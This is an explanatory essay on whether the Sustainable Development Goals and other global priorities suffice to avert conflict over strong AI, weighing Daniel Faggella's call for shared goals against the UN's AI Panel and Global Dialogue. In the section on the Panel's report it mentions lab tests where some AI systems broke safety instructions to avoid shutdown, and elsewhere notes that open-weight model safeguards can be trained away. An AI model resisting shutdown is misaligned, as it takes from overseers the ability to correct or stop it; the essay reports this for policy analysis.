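# Are existing global priorities enough for a good forty-year outcome from AI?

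## What is being asked, and what the existing efforts are

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are seventeen aims, from ending poverty to protecting the oceans, that the members of the United Nations adopted in 2015 and undertook to reach by 2030. They are the best-known example of a prioritisation effort, in which governments or experts name shared goals and then rank them or monitor progress, usually without binding anyone. The question is whether the existing priorities from such efforts will prevent conflict over very capable AI and secure a good outcome for humanity over forty years or more, or whether the world needs something else as well.

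The question comes from Daniel Faggella, the founder of Emerj, a company that does market research on AI for business. In Emerj's *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, he called current efforts at prioritisation "important, but incomplete". He argued that nations also need shared goals for the kinds of intelligence they create, and that without such goals they will probably fight. He picked the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) as a familiar example and did not insist that the UN set the new goals. His claim therefore applies to every effort to set global priorities, and a defender of existing priorities may point to any of them.

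The essay is undated but most likely dates from 2019 or soon after. Its last part is headed "Considerations for AI Power", and in *An Intro to AI Power* Faggella promised a series called "AI Power" that would run on Mondays from 6 May. That date fell on a Monday in 2019, and that introduction includes a photograph of a talk he gave in 2018. Forty years from 2019 ends in 2059, compared with 2066 if counted from 2026.

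### How the goals work

Global goals in their present style go back to the Millennium Declaration of September 2000, which 189 countries signed, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. It led to eight Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) for the period to 2015. The United Nations' list of the goals covered extreme poverty and hunger, primary education, gender equality, child mortality, maternal health, HIV/AIDS and other diseases, the environment, and a global partnership for development, but not peace.

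The MDGs were organised into goals, targets and indicators, and the SDGs kept this structure. A goal sets a direction, a target adds an amount and usually a date, and an indicator is a statistic that measures a country's progress. In the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs' *Official list of MDGs* (2015), the first target under the poverty goal is to halve, between 1990 and 2015, the share of people with incomes below a dollar a day. Its three indicators are the share of people below $1.25 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries; the poverty gap ratio, which also reflects how far below the line poor people are; and the poorest fifth's share of national consumption. The framework grew from 18 targets and 48 indicators, as listed in the UN Millennium Project's *Goals, targets and indicators*, to 21 targets and 60 indicators, as listed in Open Development Mekong's *MDG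 Targets and Indicators* (2018).

The SDGs are much broader than the MDGs. *Transforming our world*, the resolution also known as the 2030 Agenda, contains 17 goals and 169 targets. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 25 September 2015. The goals apply to rich and poor countries alike, and they add subjects that had no MDG of their own, including energy, inequality, cities, climate and (in Goal 16) peace, justice and institutions. Some targets have hard numbers, such as fewer than 70 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births by 2030. Others are loose, such as Target 16.1, which is to "significantly reduce" violence everywhere, with no amount or date.

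None of this has legal force. Governments defined the targets as "aspirational and global", and each government sets its own national targets and decides how to fit them into its plans. Governments report on their own progress through voluntary national reviews, which draw largely on their own official statistics. They present these reviews at the high-level political forum, the UN meeting that oversees the goals. The Secretary-General also prepares a yearly progress report from a common set of indicators. Governments face no penalty for missing a target or never reporting. Most targets are due in 2030, though some were due earlier (halving road deaths by 2020, ending child labour by 2025), and the resolution contains no plan for a successor.

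People close to the UN differ on whether such a document is a blueprint. One speaker at a UN event, in remarks published by the ITU's AI for Good programme, called the SDGs "the most inspiring blueprint for a better world". The UN Foundation (2026), a charity that supports the UN's work, describes the agenda as "not a policy blueprint" but a signal of what governments and their people think a good life requires. The Foundation's description fits better, because each government decides for itself what to do next.

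### What the goals contain on technology and war

The 2030 Agenda does not mention artificial intelligence, let alone AI that outperforms people. Its closest targets are about spreading technology, and none is about restraining a dangerous technology. Under Goal 9, governments promised to encourage innovation, increase research spending and the number of researchers per million people, support home-grown technology in developing countries, and aim for affordable internet access in the least developed ones. Under Goal 17, they promised to cooperate on science and technology, share knowledge on agreed terms, and get a technology bank for the least developed countries working by 2017.

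A target on dangerous AI would have fit in the same list, where governments promised to manage hazardous chemicals throughout their life cycle, end overfishing, and improve the regulation of financial markets.

Goal 16, on conflict, includes targets to reduce violence, illicit flows of arms and money, and corruption, to build accountable institutions, and to give developing countries a larger role in global governance. AI already affects some of these targets. The United Nations University notes that authorities in various countries use risk scores and similar tools in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, which bear on justice and accountable institutions. But the arms target covers only illicit arms, so two rival states could race to build AI weapons, lawfully and openly, without breaching Goal 16 until people started dying.

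There is plenty of research on AI and the SDGs, but most of it is about how AI might affect the goals, not whether the goals can help guide AI. For example, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Fuso-Nerini, 2020) reports that a panel of experts judged that AI could help with 134 of the 169 SDG targets and might hinder 59, so at least 24 targets are on both lists.

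Existing global priorities may help a little. In the resolution, governments asked the high-level political forum to consider "new and emerging issues" as well as progress, and strong AI could certainly count as one.

### Other attempts to set priorities

The SDGs do not rank their goals or targets. Governments called them "integrated and indivisible", which probably made it easier to agree on 169 targets at once. The Copenhagen Consensus, started in 2004 by the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, does rank. Its panels of economists compare the costs and benefits of different ways to spend a limited budget on the world's problems, and produce an ordered list. The method works best where the costs and benefits have a track record, as they do for vaccines or malaria nets. There has never been a war over strong AI, so any ranking of efforts to prevent one would depend heavily on guesses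 about probability.

UN members adopted the Pact for the Future at a summit in September 2024. The pact is a non-binding set of commitments on development, security, technology and reform of the UN itself. One of its annexes, the Global Digital Compact, led to two new UN bodies on AI. *Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)*, a United Nations web page from before the summit, describes the summit as part of a programme to get those older goals back on track after "significant backsliding" during the pandemic.

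The 2030 Agenda also names two other efforts. The Sendai Framework covers disaster risk and, like the SDGs, ends in 2030. Agenda 2063 is the African Union's fifty-year plan for the continent, and the only effort in this group with a horizon as long as Faggella's.

None of these bodies or documents enforces anything. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI organisations, sorts the proposals into seven models and separates political consensus-building and norm-setting from the enforcement of standards or restrictions. The SDGs and the Pact fall under consensus-building and norm-setting.

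### Strong AI, and what would count as a good outcome

Strong AI here means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. It includes both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly at human level, and superintelligence, which far exceeds humans in nearly every field. Philosophers have used the phrase differently since 1980, when John Searle applied it to the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. The definition here is only about ability. Faggella's essay also covers brain enhancement, which he expected much of humanity to have within 20 to 40 years, but the question also applies to AI alone.

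"A good outcome" is harder to define, because people who use the phrase want different things. At the least, it means avoiding a catastrophe, meaning an accident, attack or loss of control that causes death or destruction on a worldwide scale. Most people would also include avoiding a war between great powers over who builds or controls strong AI. A fuller definition requires that the benefits reach most of humanity. *Global Governance of AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, bases part of its case for international coordination on this last requirement. It warns that poor coordination would probably leave benefits and power in a small number of hands.

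Some hope for much more. Carvalho (2025) thinks AI could create "a superabundant world with unprecedented human freedom", though his paper, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is mainly about the dangers. Faggella goes further. He asks what a beneficial transition beyond humanity would look like, and in one of his scenarios, a conscious and blissful superintelligence spreads through the galaxy.

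An outcome could be good by one of these versions and bad by another. A treaty that froze AI at its present level for forty years might avert both catastrophe and war, but Faggella, who thinks no species can stay as it is for ever, might still count it as a failure. A single government that won the race without violence could deliver peace and abundance on terms that nobody else chose. The more demanding the definition of "good", the easier it is to show that existing goals fall short. The SDGs fail the galactic standard almost by definition, which tells us very little. A fairer test uses the modest version: no catastrophe, no great-power war, and benefits that most people share in. If existing efforts are not enough even for that, we can see the gap without settling what should come after humanity.

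### Necessary, helpful, sufficient

Judging whether existing priorities are "incomplete" requires distinguishing three terms. Something is necessary for a good outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, helpful if it makes the outcome more likely, and sufficient if it brings about the outcome on its own. For example, a seat belt is helpful for surviving a car journey but neither necessary nor sufficient.

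Faggella thinks the SDGs are helpful and perhaps necessary, since he believes that relieving poverty and hunger keeps society from crumbling, but he denies that they are sufficient. If "sufficient" means guaranteeing a good outcome, no list of goals is sufficient, and neither is his own proposal. Emerj's essay concedes that a unified approach is "by no means certain" to produce better results. A more useful question is whether, if governments did what they have already agreed to do, the remaining danger would be so small that new arrangements would add little.

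Even a clear "no" to that question would not prove Faggella's remedy right. Closing the gap might require a treaty, better national laws, or something nobody can yet build. The law article *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) starts from a similar point, that international governance of AI may be desirable even when it is doubtful whether international law should provide it.

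Three tests break the question into parts that evidence can reach.

**Coverage** is whether the goals name the problem. The MDGs had no goal on peace, but the SDGs, adopted fifteen years later, did. A new set of goals can therefore close a gap in coverage, although much can change before it is adopted.

**Effect** is whether the goals change what anyone does. In target 17.2, governments repeated a promise by many rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. The target covers the issue fully and the promise has lasted since a UN resolution of 1970, but most donors have never reached the figure. A country may also hit a target because its economy grew, and would have hit it without the goals.

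**Duration** is whether the effort lasts as long as the problem. The SDGs run for fifteen years. If each later set ran for the same time, governments would have to negotiate three more to reach 2066. At each negotiation, they could add AI or let the practice of setting shared goals lapse.

An effort that fails any of these tests is not enough by itself. People who accept this still disagree about what to do, and there are five main positions. The first is that the existing goals are enough if governments deliver them. The second, Faggella's, is that nations need shared goals for the kinds of intelligence they create. The third is that whatever replaces the SDGs after 2030 should cover AI and catastrophic risk. The fourth, which is more sceptical, is that goals matter much less than binding limits on AI, with inspectors to check them. The fifth is that states, rather than global bodies, should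 manage the risk through their own laws, power and bargains with each other.

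## The view that existing goals are enough if they are delivered

People who defend the existing goals can agree with Faggella that AI is dangerous and that countries may fall out over it, but they deny that new goals are the remedy. In their view, governments agreed in 2015 on what they want for humanity, then failed to deliver it. They think governments should now use AI to catch up, and base safety rules on existing law. Many UN leaders and developing countries lean towards this view. So does the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a group of universities and research institutes that scores countries on the SDGs every year and campaigns for more money to meet them.

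### The case for delivery

No government voted against the SDGs in 2015. The United States has since turned against them, but no other statement of humanity's goals has comparable support. A new negotiation would have to win equally broad support on a harder subject. Almost every government can agree that children should not die of malaria, but it would be much harder for them to agree on what sorts of artificial minds ought to exist. A failed attempt might also weaken the agreement they already have.

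AI could also do a lot to help meet the existing goals. Annalena Baerbock, who was President of the UN General Assembly in July 2026, claimed in a UN statement published by IT-Online that well-governed AI could speed up progress on nearly every goal. Carme Artigas and James Manyika, who led an earlier UN advisory body on AI, made a similar claim in Project Syndicate in 2024, on condition that many more people and countries have a part in the technology.

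The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) ("the Panel"), the UN's new group of forty experts, gives some examples. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can end in blindness. Together with an existing care network that could treat them, it saved the sight of thousands. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on maths practice than those without AI, but underperformed in a later assessment. A tutoring system that gave guided hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and reduced the later harm. Both cases fit the view of the SDGs' defenders fairly well, because AI did good where there was a working health service or careful teaching around it, which the SDGs already ask governments to provide.

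Being left out of AI is a harm too. The Panel reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for all other countries. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has rendered smallpox as syphilis and intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English.

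This leads to the argument from capacity-building, where capacity means the ability to test, adapt and regulate AI as well as to use it. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and the UN's trade and development body counts 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. A government that cannot test a model cannot tell whether it is safe, enforce a rule about it, or check whether a neighbour is keeping an agreement. If that is right, money for capacity is also money for safety, and developing countries' requests for it are relevant to discussions of safety.

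Defenders think existing law already provides many of the rules needed. The UN Charter has banned the threat or use of force between states since 1945, so a war of conquest over strong AI would be as illegal as any other. Human rights treaties cover many of the harms that AI does to people. When somebody cloned the voice of a sitting head of state to tell voters to stay away from a primary election, the right to take part in public affairs already applied. Researchers analysed more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, found that human rights considerations guided the authorities effectively, and used the decisions to develop a practical way to assess AI's effects on rights. The Panel's conclusion is one any defender of existing goals could adopt: "Most instruments needed already exist; the open question is how to apply them."

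This view is persuasive for surveillance, discrimination and fraud, but much less so for a race between great powers. The UN Charter forbids attacks and threats of attack, but it does not stop a state from building ever more capable AI systems until a rival panics. A defender could answer that the Charter also obliges states to settle disputes peacefully, and that the Security Council can act on threats to the peace. But the United States and China, the two states most likely to be in the race, can each veto such action.

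### How many of the goals AI could help with

The best-known evidence that AI can serve most of the goals comes from Ricardo Vinuesa, Francesco Fuso-Nerini and eight colleagues, who looked for published evidence that AI would help or hinder each target. They found evidence that it would help 134 targets and hinder 59. In their 2019 preprint, the counts were 128 and 58.

The experts in this exercise were the authors themselves. According to the preprint by Vinuesa, Fuso-Nerini and colleagues, one or more authors searched the literature on each goal, another reviewed the result, and they discussed it in regular meetings over about six months until they agreed. They accepted studies of real uses and of laboratory tests, reports from bodies such as the UN, and documented commercial products, but not conjecture or press coverage. One published study was enough to link a target to AI, although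 nearly all the targets had several.

AI could both help and hinder progress towards the target on extreme poverty. Satellite images and AI can show where the poorest people live, but AI may also raise the qualifications that jobs require and so widen inequality.

The figure of 134 counts possible connections and does not measure how large any of them is. Vinuesa and his colleagues knew this was a problem. Many of the studies they relied on used prototypes or small data sets, and they warned that AI researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good news, while harms can take longer to show up. When they weighted each connection by how well the evidence suited it, the share of targets that AI could help fell from 79 to 71 per cent, and the share it might hinder fell from 35 to 23 per cent. The larger fall for harms means that the evidence for them was weaker, not that they were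 less likely.

The study is weakest on the goal most relevant to war, Goal 16, which covers peace and institutions. In the preprint, one author handled this goal, with one reviewer, and the group admitted that there was "limited understanding" of how AI might affect institutions. The study also predates ChatGPT and the AI agents that now act on their own, so it is better read as a record of what researchers thought possible in 2019 than as a forecast.

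Vinuesa and his colleagues had judged that AI could help with every target under the goals on poverty, water and energy. But *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, a 2026 systematic review, lists no adopted uses with a direct link to any of those three goals. Industry and infrastructure accounted for 44.4 per cent of the uses, health for 27.2 per cent, and peace and institutions for 5.8 per cent. The review counts only direct links, so it may miss a tool that raises a poor farmer's income by improving harvests. Still, people seem to adopt AI where there is already money and infrastructure, and the SDGs exist largely for places that have little of either.

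Vinuesa himself did not think the list of goals was complete. In *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals* (2021), he and Goh backed an eighteenth goal on digital technologies.

### The UN's machinery for AI

If the existing goals are to guide AI, somebody has to connect them to it. That job falls to two bodies that UN members promised in the Global Digital Compact. After months of negotiation, governments adopted the details without a vote on 26 August 2025, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel assesses the scientific evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss what to do. The Dialogue's official purpose, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance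 inaugural meeting*, includes "enabling AI to contribute to the implementation of the Sustainable Development Goals". In this sense the UN has already chosen the view this section describes, since its main forum on AI exists partly to serve the goals set in 2015.

The resolution restricts both bodies to "the non-military domain", so the Panel does not cover autonomous weapons or any other military use of AI. This probably made agreement easier, but it also excludes much of what two rival states would be most likely to fight about.

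Members of the Panel serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, disclose conflicts of interest, and elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI Modalities Resolution count*. The General Assembly appointed the forty members from more than 2,600 candidates, and no country has more than two. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

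Governments argued about how independent the Panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating its members. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for governments to influence the scientists. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. They did agree that big technology companies should have no influence, but four of the forty members work mainly for big American technology companies.

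The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The central warning in its official summary is that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with what AI can do. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. More than forty types of governance instrument exist, from binding laws to company pledges, but they are fragmented and their effects are rarely measured. Policymakers also face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, because if they wait until a danger is well proven, it may be too late to act. At the launch, Bengio went further, saying science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary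 report on AI governance* (2026).

These findings only partly support the case for existing goals. The Panel agrees that AI can support the SDGs, and much of its report is about unequal capacity. But it also warns of a "race to the bottom" between companies and between countries. It thinks rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could reduce this risk, and no SDG target covers such action by governments.

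Most of the world's governments attended the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures, with more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

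In the consultation beforehand, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most of the other groups put safety first, according to the statement in IT-Online. Most governments represent countries that do not build advanced AI, so they may well see exclusion as the more immediate danger. A less flattering explanation is that most governments would receive help with capacity-building, while the work on safety would fall to a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Either way, the result shows that governments would probably start by spreading AI if they simply delivered on their present priorities.

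The two co-chairs of the Dialogue, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine who can develop and govern AI.
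- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

None of the four deals with losing control of AI or with rivalry between the states that build it, although safety and human oversight were on the agenda. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, campaign groups called the meeting "a welcome beginning" and asked for a more inclusive second round that did more for human rights.

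The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair that second round in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Panel's next annual report should be ready by then. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs must lead consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for the international governance of AI. These will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. This is harder than the first co-chairs' job, because they could summarise the Geneva discussion in their own words, while the common understandings need the agreement of governments that still differ on scope, priorities and institutions. If governments included the danger of uncontrolled AI in the common understandings, defenders of the existing goals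 would have a good reply to Faggella, because the world would have named the problem without inventing new ultimate aims.

### Whether machinery that binds nobody can work

This process cannot compel governments or companies to do anything. The Panel cannot prescribe policy, the Dialogue produces a summary, and the common understandings are only an input to the review of a non-binding compact.

The usual reply is that states must first agree on the facts, since they rarely accept binding rules on a danger they do not believe in. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Panel's first meeting in March 2026 that its work would help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts", and from there to guardrails and cooperation (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The obvious precedent is climate change,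 where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990 and governments agreed a treaty two years later.

This precedent helps less than it seems to. Governments help to choose the climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, which makes the results awkward for them to disown but stretches each cycle to six or seven years. The AI Panel reports every year and limits government involvement, so it is faster and harder to politicise, but a government can easily ignore a report it did not help to produce. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that complete isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to them. Even on climate, global emissions rose well above their 1990 level despite shared facts and a treaty.

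Nine-tenths of the largest clusters' computing power is in the United States and China, so a great deal also depends on what those two governments do with the Panel's findings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes them as moving apart in the same months that the Dialogue began. The defenders are right that a non-binding process can prepare the way for a binding one, but so far this process has mainly changed what governments discuss.

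### Whether spreading AI deepens dependence

Bradley McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, criticises the capacity-building argument. He agrees with the Panel that a few firms hold too much power. But the UN also wants AI to spread quickly through poorer countries, with private investment paying for much of it. A country could build data centres through its own companies and still run them on Nvidia chips, Microsoft or Amazon cloud services and OpenAI models, so it would have more AI but hardly any more control over it. McNeil expects a proposed Global AI Fund to have the same result if technology companies supply its money, computing power and expertise. He accepts that the UN could not force a redistribution of control, but thinks it should at least admit the contradiction.

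McNeil overstates the Panel's support for the fund by treating it as the Panel's own answer to dependence. The Panel attributes the idea to the Secretary-General and writes only that it "may help". The Panel also raises much of McNeil's concern itself, warning that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI "while losing practical control" over its standards and safeguards. It suggests that coalitions of countries pool their money, data, computing power and talent, because building advanced AI has become too expensive for most countries to do alone. A defender of capacity-building can add that staying out does not prevent dependence, since people in countries with no capacity will use foreign AI anyway, and nobody there will be able to inspect it.

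Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are probably the most practical way to reduce dependence. A hospital can run one on its own machines, keep its patients' data in the country and adapt the model to a local language, and the developer cannot cut it off. Chinese, French and Emirati developers have released such models, so the hospital is not limited to a few American companies. It still needs chips, however, and one company has at least 80 per cent of the world market in each of three steps in making them: Nvidia in design, TSMC in leading-edge production and ASML in the most advanced lithography machines.

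Open weights also create safety risks. Users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and the developer cannot see this happen or take the model back. The Panel rates developers' ability to prevent misuse of such models as "almost none". This matters little for today's crop forecasts but would matter a great deal for a model that could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. The SDGs give governments no way to decide when a model is too dangerous to share.

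## The view that nations need shared goals for the kinds of intelligence they create

Faggella would agree that the SDGs give governments no way to judge when a model is too dangerous to share, but he thinks they lack more than a safety rule. Governments have never agreed on what they want strong AI for. Some people want AI to remain a tool under human control forever, others want to merge with it, and a few want it to take over. He expects nations that pursue different goals for AI to end up fighting, however much progress they make against hunger or malaria.

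He made the case in two essays for his company, Emerj. He proposed the goals in the essay on the SDGs, then gave fuller reasons and admitted more doubts in *The International Governance of AI*, subtitled "We Unite or We Fight". The second essay must date from July 2019 or later, because it mentions Microsoft's first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

### The argument in steps

Faggella lists four assumptions openly and leaves some of the later steps for the reader to fill in. In full, the argument runs:

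1. Within 20 to 40 years, much of humanity will have enhanced its thinking with technology, for example by linking brains to computers.
2. Humanity is reasonably likely to develop superintelligence this century.
3. Every species either dies out or turns into something else, and humanity is no exception.
4. People and states are amoral, and they fight whenever fighting serves their aims.
5. Enhancement and superintelligence make possible futures so unlike each other that nations, political parties and religious groups will want different ones.
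6. The SDGs relieve suffering in the near term but do not say which of these futures to seek or avoid.
7. If each nation chooses for itself, the result will be an arms race, domination by the strongest, and probably war.
8. Agreement on which futures to seek, with some way to monitor and guide research, is among the only ways out.
9. So existing priorities are important but incomplete, and nations need shared goals for the kinds of intelligence they create.

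He imagines very different futures. In one, people spend most of their time in virtual reality, more productive and blissful than anyone today. In another, AI does most of the work and people devote themselves to charity, art and each other. The world might also ban brain enhancement and limit AI so that humans remain dominant for as long as possible. Or some nations might ban enhancement while others promote it. This last case best shows why he expects trouble, because a country with a ban would have to coexist with one whose citizens could outthink its own.

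His claim about the SDGs is mostly right, and he rightly points out that governments could agree on relieving suffering because hardly anyone objects to it. He then asks whether the highest imaginable goal, a hundred years from now, is a planet of slightly happier people and animals. Plenty of readers would answer yes. The UN Foundation uses the SDGs in much this spirit, sorting them into growth and poverty, public services, governance and safety, and resources and environment, and asking how AI affects human well-being in each. The goals arguably already imply a future in which people live decent lives and run their own affairs. But it is easy to lose sight of people running their own affairs, because a benevolent superintelligence that fed, schooled and policed everybody could meet many SDG targets with no human in charge.

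The argument is weakest where it moves from the arms race to the remedy. If uncoordinated choices do lead to a race, nations might need limits on what they build, or inspectors, or a hotline. It would take a further argument to show that they need a common view of the future. Faggella also uses "conflict" for both disagreement and war. He writes that a disjointed world would "inevitably" produce conflict, and later that there is no way around conflict even with coordination. The second statement can only be about disagreement, because he hopes diplomacy will settle it, and war doesn't become inevitable just because disagreement is.

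### The two goals

Faggella's first goal is for the world to sort possible futures into those that most people, or at least many, consider "probably beneficial" and those they consider "probably detrimental". He thinks change never stops, so nations would revise the lists as they learned more rather than choose a final destination. He expects this to save nations from repeating each other's experiments, help everyone learn more about the risks, and provide a peaceful way to change course. It might also reduce clashes over things like gene-edited babies.

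The companion essay proposes that humanity start with its ultimate values, then consider which futures it prefers in 100 to 200 years and then in 20 to 60 years, and only after that decide what policies it needs now and who should do what.

The second goal is worldwide transparency and steering of research. If a council of nations declared some kind of AI or brain enhancement "unsafe for now", inspectors would have to check that no company or country was building it. They could not read all the code on the world's computers, so they would need proxies, which are signs of the research that are easier to observe. Faggella does not name any, though later proposals often use the specialised chips that train AI. He mentions nuclear and chemical weapons agreements as limited precedents and thinks strong AI would need "an entirely new level of governance".

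Steering is a much bigger demand than transparency because it requires a state to let others help decide what it does, not just to show them what it is doing. Many governments accept transparency without steering. Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, let inspectors into their reactors but still run their own energy programmes.

Faggella concedes that nations need not work through the UN, and others have since worked out some alternatives. In a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse compare an AGI project led by the UN with projects led by one government, by private companies or by a coalition. One of their models is Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites as commercial infrastructure. They discuss who should build AGI, so a coalition of this kind could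 go ahead without agreeing on what should come after humanity.

He also calls his own plan "unreasonably optimistic", but he is encouraged by the creation of the UN, which many people had thought impossible. But it took a world war to create the UN, and in the companion essay he accepts that united governance may be impossible without another war, which might kill everyone. In the same essay he calls agreement on preferable futures "probably impossible". It can still be right to attempt something that will probably fail if the attempt doesn't interfere with something more achievable, but his critics think his might.

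Faggella concedes that an ungoverned race, with all its conflict, might produce a more capable AI that was better at surviving and spreading through the galaxy. He also says it is impossible to tell which paths would lead to more suffering. Anyone who cares mainly about what comes after humanity would then have some reason to let the race continue.

### His predictions about the powerful and the less powerful

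Faggella predicted how states and firms would behave once international governance looked likely. The "tech powerful" would oppose it, favour fast development, keep the most advanced work at home and want permanent seats on any new body, like those on the UN Security Council. The "less powerful" would support governance, oppose permanent seats, prefer slower development and ask for a share of the research on grounds of fairness. Both would form blocs. Some powerful companies, expecting rules anyway, would embrace them early to get ahead of competitors.

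Much of this fits what happened in 2025 and 2026. Developing countries bargained as a bloc over the UN's AI Panel. In the consultation before the Geneva Dialogue, governments put capacity-building first, which is close to asking for a share of the research. The United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and told the UN that September that it rejected centralised global governance of AI. Companies split over the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI in 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed and Meta refused to sign. The signatories' motives are harder to establish, because signing also made it easier to comply with a law that already applied to them.

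A later example is a lecture that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave at Harvard in October 2026. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, in The Harvard Salient, reports that he suggested restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. He wanted to do this through agreements and incentives for companies, because he feared that direct regulation would drive dangerous work underground. The writer complained that a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, would end up with a monopoly. This is close to what Faggella predicted, but the account comes from a hostile critic, and a company seeking an advantage is unlikely to begin by asking the state to take it over.

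Two of Faggella's predictions did badly. China is powerful in AI, but in July 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. Faggella could reply that China trails the United States and so, as the weaker side, has an interest in shared rules, but "powerful" would then have to mean "in the lead", which is narrower than what he wrote. He was also wrong to expect less powerful countries to want slower development, since most of them have asked for AI of their own, and soon. No AI body yet has enough power to make permanent seats worth fighting over.

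The successes partly support his view that states follow their interests. They offer little support for his prediction of war, because a state can oppose global governance for selfish reasons for decades without attacking anybody.

### From shared goals to a "worthy successor"

Faggella started a podcast, *The Trajectory*, in March 2024 and was still pointing listeners to the SDG essay that year, according to the episode notes in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Trajectory*. His first series was about where AGI should lead. Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on AI safety, argued for a pause. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, argued that regulating it may do more harm than good. Dileep George of Google DeepMind wanted to keep strong AI as a tool rather than a successor. Faggella presumably picked guests who would disagree, but their disagreement is still discouraging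 for anyone who hopes that nearly 200 governments will agree.

He also drew up a three-by-three grid, the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. According to London Futurists' notes to an interview with him, one axis shows the future a person wants as AI grows more powerful, and the other shows the methods they would use to get there. The grid shows that two governments could want the same future and still race each other to it. Faggella expects a "political singularity", when the public realises that the most important question is whether, and on what conditions, humanity should create an AI with godlike powers.

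He thinks it should, if the AI is good enough. In his view, the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide how life develops from then on. The definition appears in a WIRED report, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, on a symposium he held. He told the reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition", not about AGI that serves humanity forever as a tool. The Future of Life Institute had already asked him about the idea, and about whether humanity should eventually create AGI at all, in *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024).

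Faggella still covers governance, in a separate series he began in November 2024. In its tenth episode Xue Lan, a Chinese scholar of public policy, argued that AGI governance must evolve as an "adaptive network", according to The Trajectory. By then Faggella had also devoted many hours to a series on successors, which has reached at least its nineteenth instalment on The Trajectory. In his early essays he mostly asked humanity to choose a future, but he now campaigns for a particular one.

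This makes Faggella's position harder to defend as a basis for agreement. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) understands him to mean that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. This is a critic's paraphrase, and Shapiro, who once held a similar view, admits being unsure of the details. But Faggella said in the companion essay that there was no universal "right" in morality, and if so, whether a successor is worthy depends on who is judging. Two governments could each build a machine that their own citizens would gladly obey and the other side found monstrous, which is the outcome shared goals were supposed to prevent.

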